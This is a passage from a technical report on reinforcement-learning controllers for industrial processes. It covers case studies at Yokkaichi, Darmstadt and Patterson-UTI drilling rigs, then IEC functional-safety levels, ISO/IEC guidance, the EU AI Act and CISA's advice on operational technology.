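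*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, reports stable control of simulated distillation after about 30 learning iterations. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor behind the algorithm, says in a Yokogawa statement (2023) that reducing the number of trials made reinforcement learning commercially possible for the company. But if the trials run in a simulator, reducing their number saves computing time and doesn't make the plant safer.

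Engineers build safety into the training as a penalty. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, explains in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that they set boundaries and the agent loses reward as it strays from the desired outcome. As in the Chinese data centre, the penalty is part of the reward rather than a separate constraint, so the plant's own protection has to enforce the safety limits.

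### Six months of typing in the advice

An older FKDPP installation, at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, has a longer record. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes how ENEOS Materials handed this job to FKDPP.

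The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the agent in it. Engineers reviewed the agent's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its actions or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The agent controlled the valves itself only after this period, and within fixed limits. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier"; the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the agent off.

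Over six months of advice, at one adjustment every 15 minutes, the operators had as many as 17,000 chances to catch a mistake. Reviewing the advice added little work because they were already making these adjustments.

In early 2022, the agent ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification. If each day is treated as a separate trial, then by the 3/n rule this record rules out only takeover rates above about one day in twelve. The later record is stronger. Sakura reports more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model, through outdoor temperature swings of about 40 °C, with about 40 per cent less steam used than under manual control.

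The 40 per cent saving is measured against people adjusting valves by hand, and ENEOS chose a task that conventional controllers had not solved. The saving would probably be smaller where a good automatic controller already runs. Yokogawa evidently expects wider demand, though. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news item, reports that the November 2026 release of CENTUM includes FKDPP control as a standard function.

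### The factory where the simulator was too kind

The ETA Research Factory, a testbed of the Technical University of Darmstadt, is the most useful of the cases because its researchers published a disappointing result. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse an earlier deployment that Lademann also led. The controller ran a heating network with a gas boiler, a storage tank and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce heat and electricity. A second tank, the buffer, sits between this equipment and the heat consumers.

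Much of the difficulty was in defining the task. The controller needs an estimate of how much heat the storage tank holds, which is hard to get because the water forms layers of different temperatures and the tank has only three sensors. It would also benefit from forecasts of heat demand and electricity prices, which the deployed version did not have. Running costs are measured in money, but a cold production line or a worn engine has no obvious price, so the researchers had to choose how to weight them, using the existing rule-based controller as a reference.

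The discount factor γ is also difficult to set. The controller acts every 180 seconds, or 480 times a day. With γ at 0.99, a saving that arrives a day later counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, so the controller gets little credit for filling the tank while conditions are favourable. With γ at 0.999, the saving keeps 62 per cent of its value after a day but only about 3 per cent after a week, which matters because factory demand follows a weekly pattern. The group chose γ by automatic search but still suspects that the chosen value gave too little weight to the future.

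Lademann and colleagues describe three kinds of protection. The policy had only three options for each of the four devices, such as off or one of two fixed temperature settings. An action mask, which removes forbidden choices before the policy selects one, kept each heat and power unit running for at least three hours after it started. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range. The local controls for pumps and valves stayed active throughout.

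The last of these works only after a limit has been crossed, whereas a barrier function would slow the approach to it. It also does little for the heat users, because the target at the top of the tank is 70 °C during production and the water can be much too cool for the factory long before the fallback responds.

The group trained the policy in a simulator built from physical equations and calibrated with measurements. In a two-day check, the simulated totals were within 6 per cent of the measured totals for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. The table compares the policy with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three real days.

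| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Factory: rules | Factory: learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Running time per start, heat and power units, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

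In simulation, the learned policy cut costs by 18 per cent and kept the water slightly closer to its target. In the factory, it cost 4 per cent more than the rules, and its shortfall in heat supply was three times as large. Each controller ran for only three days, and the tanks started at different temperatures, so the small difference in cost may not be meaningful. These limitations are less likely to explain the difference in heat supply.

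The policy also operated oddly, repeatedly switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never using the second heat and power unit. This made the network more stable but did not respond to changing electricity prices, the main reason to have a storage tank. Operators who know the old rules might well distrust such behaviour even if it worked.

Lademann and colleagues write that the policy did worse in the factory than in simulation on measures including wear, but on wear their own figures show the opposite. The heat and power units ran for 10.8 hours per start in the factory and 4.4 in simulation. They also treat the temperature shortfall as a record of limit violations, although it counts only water that is too cold and would miss overheating above 85 °C. They do not report how often the fallback took over.

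The group plans to try offline learning next, to depend less on a detailed simulator and make better use of operating data. When it calibrated its simulator, several values ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign that the values were compensating for something missing from the model or for faulty measurements. Manufacturers often do not disclose how their equipment's built-in controllers work, which makes the equipment harder to simulate. Whenever equipment ages or the electricity tariff changes, somebody may also have to adjust the simulator, train again and repeat the search for good settings.

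Records come from the real network, so they avoid the simulator's errors. But most records of an ordinary heating system show a rule-based controller applying the same rules repeatedly, and the three days under the learned policy contain only 1,440 decisions. A testbed's owners can at least vary the settings on purpose to collect better data.

### Generators that learned from a hundred rigs

A drilling rig makes its own electricity. Running too many generators wastes fuel and wears them out, while running too few may delay drilling. *Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls* (Whitfield, 2026) describes how the drilling contractor Patterson-UTI trained an agent to advise on how many to run.

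The company's earlier system followed fixed rules based on recent power readings. It sometimes recommended shutting down a generator shortly before demand rose again, and many drillers disabled or overrode it. The new agent uses a standard method, the deep Q-network, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. The agent can add a generator, remove one or leave the number unchanged. The company trained it on two months of data from each of 104 rigs, about 17 years of operation.

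Donepudi and colleagues consider deep Q-networks unsuitable for process control because they need many trials and are sensitive to the training data. Patterson-UTI could use one because its problem is unusual in that the demand for power comes mainly from the drilling and hardly depends on how many generators share the load. Suppose each generator supplies 1,000 kW, three are running, and the log shows a demand of 1,700 kW now and 2,300 kW five minutes later. Two generators would be enough now but 300 kW short in five minutes. The log is enough to calculate this, even if no driller tried running two generators at that moment.

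A critic trained on boiler logs must extrapolate to predict the effect of an untried valve setting. On a rig, simple arithmetic gives most of the answer, and Patterson-UTI estimated the short-term effect of every feasible change during training. The method is offline in that the agent never acted on a rig while learning, but it avoids much of the difficulty that pessimism and behaviour constraints were invented to solve. The arithmetic is least reliable for periods when power ran short, because the log records how much power the rig received, not how much it needed.

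Patterson-UTI first compared several agents with the old rules in simulation. It measured how many generators were running, how many changes occurred per day, and how often demand within the next five minutes would have exceeded the available power. Every agent beat the rules on at least one measure, and some beat them on all three.

In 2023 and 2024, the company tried the agent on nine rigs that had used the old system and were chosen for their variable loads. The agent's recommendations appeared as pop-ups that the driller could accept or dismiss. Generator shutdowns fell by a median of 2.3 a day and ignored recommendations by 5.9 a day, while the average number of generators running rose by only 0.04.

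This is good evidence of less switching, and so probably less wear. It does not show lower fuel use, because about as many generators were running as before, and the company still plans to measure fuel and maintenance. The fall in ignored recommendations is also hard to interpret, because the agent issued fewer alerts and Whitfield does not give the share that drillers accepted. He also gives no field figures for power shortages, although mistimed shutdowns had turned drillers against the old system.

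### When a simulator is another form of the log

Most simulators are partly fitted to logs, so training in a simulator and training on logs are less different than they look. The important distinction is where the prediction for an untried action comes from.

Suppose a heater of constant but unknown power warms a stream of water, and the records cover only flows between 9 and 11 kilograms a second. At a flow of 10, the water warms by 4 °C. An energy balance requires the temperature rise to halve when the flow doubles, so one measurement is enough to predict a rise of 2 °C at a flow of 20. A straight line fitted to the same records matches them to within about 0.05 °C but predicts no warming at a flow of 20. A neural network can fit more shapes than a straight line, but those records would not determine which curve it should follow outside their range.

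Engineers can therefore fit a physical simulator to narrow logs and still get useful predictions beyond them, provided the equations are right. If a network has learned the whole response from the logs, the simulator has the same gaps as the logs, and the two routes differ only in degree. Donepudi and colleagues describe a workflow of this kind for FKDPP, in which a program uses deep learning to turn two years of process history into a simulator, and the agent trains inside it. DeepThermal did much the same for boilers but added filters for doubtful predictions, which Donepudi and colleagues do not mention. Yokogawa has not published how much of the Fadhili simulator came from physics and how much from records.

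Gopalakrishnan says that FKDPP does not depend too heavily on the simulator's accuracy. The long record at Yokkaichi partly supports his claim, although controlling only two valves and having six months of supervised advice may explain the success just as well.

### What each route demands

Simulator training suits a plant with well-understood physics and an energy bill large enough to justify the cost of modelling. Gopalakrishnan says a typical FKDPP project takes one to two years, which is longer than the seven to eight months that Donepudi and colleagues quote for conventional advanced process control, a method they criticise as slow. Conventional projects include step testing, in which engineers move one control at a time and record the response. Skipping these tests avoids disturbing the plant but loses the kind of data that ordinary logs lack most.

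Learning from logs takes less modelling effort if the records are broad enough. Patterson-UTI had a fleet of similar machines, and a hundred rigs at different stages of drilling produce a variety of data that one rig would take years to collect. Its control hardware was also already in place, so the agent only had to replace the old rules. A company with a single plant lacks both the varied records and the installed hardware.

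Both routes need operators' time. Real equipment may behave differently from the simulator an agent was trained in, as in Darmstadt, and people have to be watching when it does. An advisory system loses its value when operators stop reading its advice, as had already happened with Patterson-UTI's first system.

Engineers could combine the two routes by having the controller first advise operators, as it did at Yokkaichi, and using the logs from that period to correct the simulator or train a critic. DeepThermal's developers similarly planned to retrain on new logs. Operators would still reject the most doubtful proposals, so the least certain actions would remain untested.

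## What standards and law require of a learned controller and its data

Industry has long separated the equipment that runs a process from the equipment that protects people when the process goes wrong. A company can therefore use a neural network to control a distillation column without certifying the network as a safety device. The plants at Fadhili and Yokkaichi, for example, kept their interlocks when learned agents took over control of valves.

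### Control and protection

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. The first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) distinguishes the basic process control system, which keeps temperatures and flows where the operators want them, from the safety instrumented system. The safety instrumented system makes the process safe, usually by shutting it down, when a measurement crosses a limit. A second edition followed in 2016.

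The owner need not build the control system to the IEC standard, provided that the system's failures cannot compromise the protection. If it is not built to the standard, the risk assessment must assume that it causes at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. If the owner also counts the control system as a layer of protection, the assessment must assume that this layer reduces the risk by a factor of less than 10.

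Safety functions can be credited with more risk reduction, but they have to meet the standard's requirements for design, testing and maintenance. The IEC grades them by safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
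| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a trip that closes a fuel valve at high pressure. The right-hand column is for a function that must work continuously. For such a function, the rate of dangerous failures equals the rate of hazards, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains.

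Under these rules, a plant that ran a learned safety filter such as V-OCBF on its ordinary control computer could claim only a risk reduction factor below 10, however well the filter did in tests. To claim more, the plant would have to build the filter to the standard, which also requires an assessment of the simulators and other tools used in development. The IEC adds that the control system itself may have started the dangerous event. A filter that shares the policy's sensors and learned model could easily fail at the same time as the policy.

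### What an interlock leaves to the controller

Suppose a trip fails one time in 50, which puts it in SIL 1. If the control system causes a dangerous situation once in 11 years, the trip will fail to stop one about every 570 years. If a learned controller saves steam by working close to the pressure limit and needs the trip every eight months, the same trip will fail to stop a dangerous situation about every 33 years. IEC 61508 would also no longer let engineers rate the trip by the middle column, which is for functions needed at most once a year.

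Even when the trip works, shutting down and restarting carry risks. Wear can also go unnoticed. In the Darmstadt simulation, the learned policy started the heat and power units far more often than the old rules did, and pressure and temperature trips do not respond to frequent starts.

IEC also warns about failures that affect control and protection together. If both rely on similar gauges and these stick at a normal reading for the same reason, the policy may keep raising the pressure while the trip does nothing.

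A plant's risk assessment assumes a rate of demands on the protection system, based on the controller in use at the time. The IEC requires procedures for comparing that rate with the actual rate in operation. After a learned controller takes over, engineers should therefore count the trips and compare their rate with the assumed one.

Medicine has no full equivalent of this arrangement. An infusion pump can block a dose above a fixed maximum, but it can't detect a dose that is within that limit but wrong for the particular patient.

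### Two years of logs and the lowest safety level

The numbers look much worse if the policy has to keep the process safe without an interlock. By the 3/n rule, two years of logs (17,520 hours) without a dangerous failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 1.7 in 10,000 per hour. SIL 1 requires a rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour, 17 times lower. Showing this would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years, and SIL 2 would take more than 340 years.

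Even this comparison is generous, because the logs record the operators' control, not the new policy's. The agent at Yokkaichi has its own record, but four years without a dangerous failure would still leave the upper bound on its failure rate at nearly nine times the SIL 1 limit. Thirty-five identical plants could collect enough hours in a year, but companies train each policy for its own plant, so a year without a dangerous failure at one plant is weak evidence about another.

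The gap also matters for a plant with interlocks. The IEC forbids the owner to assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, but a new controller may fail more often than that. The two years of logs are compatible with 1.5 failures a year, or one every eight months, as in the example above.

For random hardware faults, engineers normally establish a safety level from component failure data rather than by waiting for decades. A bad decision by a policy is what the IEC calls a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and disappears only when engineers change the design. The IEC accepts that engineers can assess many such causes only qualitatively. They specify what the function must do, review the design against that specification and test it. A trained network gives them much less to review because most of its behaviour comes from data.

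### Guidance on learned components

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, takes up this problem. It is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. As an example of how to classify AI by its use, it gives these levels:

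- Level A is for AI inside a safety system in operation. A1 allows automated decisions and A2 does not, for instance when the AI only runs diagnostics.
- Level B is for AI used only to develop a safety system, with the same division into B1 and B2.
- Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.
- Level D is for AI that cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

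ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A learned optimiser that moves valves does this, so separate interlocks are not enough to put it in level D. The AI in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) fits level D better, because it informs operators about a gas leak while a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently. But if operators relied on the display when deciding whether to leave an area, a wrong prediction could still put them in danger.

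ISO/IEC warns that if training data miss important cases, the model will be wrong, and adding more ordinary cases can move it further from rare but real behaviour. This applies closely to offline learning, where another year of routine logs could reduce the influence of the few dangerous episodes a plant has recorded. ISO/IEC also warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier testing, because the system gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers checked.

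ISO/IEC is preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. It registered the first part, *Requirements*, as a project in May 2024. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples of application, closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope includes both AI within safety functions and conventional functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system. Learned optimisers depend on the second arrangement today.

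### When the EU AI Act applies

Standards such as IEC 61511 become binding mainly through contracts, regulators and national law. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly, but its detailed rules on safety and data apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I lists product laws, such as those for medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A sepsis policy sold as dosing software would probably qualify.

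The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment called the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

Whether a controller counts as a safety component depends partly on the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the draft, an Annex III infrastructure component must directly protect physical integrity, for example by detecting danger or limiting harm. The draft excludes systems that only improve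 efficiency or cost. The operator must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same controller could be high-risk at one power station and not at another.

An energy optimiser with separate protection is therefore probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page supports this reading by excluding a system that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. DeepThermal's advice to boiler operators would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules for the same reason.

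It is less certain whether closed-loop control counts as high-risk. The Commission's examples of excluded electricity systems all forecast, monitor, check or advise, and none controls equipment. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, even though one of its main benefits is better traffic flow, because a malfunction could cause accidents. The examples are also hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check.

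A policy trained by offline safe learning to keep furnace pressure below a limit might count as limiting possible harm, which is one of the safety functions in the draft. A supplier could therefore bring its policy under the Act by advertising that it enforces safety limits, while a plain efficiency optimiser with fewer precautions could stay outside.

McCann FitzGerald notes that infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining on new logs counts as a significant design change, but connecting an advisory policy directly to the valves more plausibly would.

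### What Article 10 asks of the data

Article 10 of the Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used. Developers must account for where the data came from, how they cleaned and labelled them, and what they assume the data measure. They must also look for biases that could affect health and safety, identify gaps and decide how to deal with them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus changes include a wider legal basis for processing data to detect bias, which matters more for patient records than for furnace temperatures.

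The reference to the intended purpose matters because a plant's log can be representative for one policy but not for another. The log may represent past operation perfectly and be a good basis for a policy that imitates the operators. But a policy meant to improve on them will choose settings that the log hardly contains. Test data have the same weakness, because records kept back from training still come from the old controller.

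Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for coverage or for the number of dangerous episodes, so the developer has to argue that the data are sufficient. For infrastructure systems under Annex III, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside body. The IEC standard for safety instrumented systems is stricter about independence and requires the assessment team to include at least one senior person from outside the design team.

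Other articles require risk management, automatic logging and human oversight. If a system keeps learning in service, Article 15 also requires measures against feedback loops, in which its own outputs distort the data it later learns from. A policy retrained on its own logs could have this problem, because the actions it avoids gradually disappear from the data.

### Official guidance for plants outside the Act

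Plant owners whose optimiser falls outside the high-risk rules can still use voluntary guidance written for industrial control. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). "Operational technology" means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Owners who follow the guidance first consider whether an established technology would do the job.

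CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Taken literally, this would remove most of the benefit of a policy that resets fans every five minutes. The guidance also allows a more practical arrangement, in which a person intervenes when safety thresholds or readings from other sensors indicate a need. Operators also need to practise manual control, since they may lose the skill while the AI runs the plant.

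CISA recommends that every AI-enabled process be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, as the Darmstadt factory's could, and that owners set thresholds for doing so in advance. It also recommends that owners add the new ways the AI can fail to their existing safety procedures, and test the AI on separate equipment before using it in production.

Under the guidance, owners should control where training data are stored and who can change them, which would make the data harder to poison. The guidance describes safety-related edge cases as difficult to capture and operators' expertise as necessary for building a good dataset. Owners should also log the AI's inputs and outputs under the AI's own identity, which would let engineers separate the policy's actions from the operators' when they retrain the policy.

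CISA prefers designs in which data leave the control network without giving outside systems permanent access to it. Such a design works for an advisory system that runs outside the network, but a closed-loop controller running there would have to send commands back in. Running the policy inside the plant's control system, as Yokogawa does, avoids opening a permanent route from outside.

The guidance also recommends continuously refining models with new plant data, which conflicts with ISO/IEC's warning about continuous improvement. A plant can reconcile the two by collecting data continuously but releasing a retrained policy only at intervals, after repeating the tests. It would also have to keep the previous version available.
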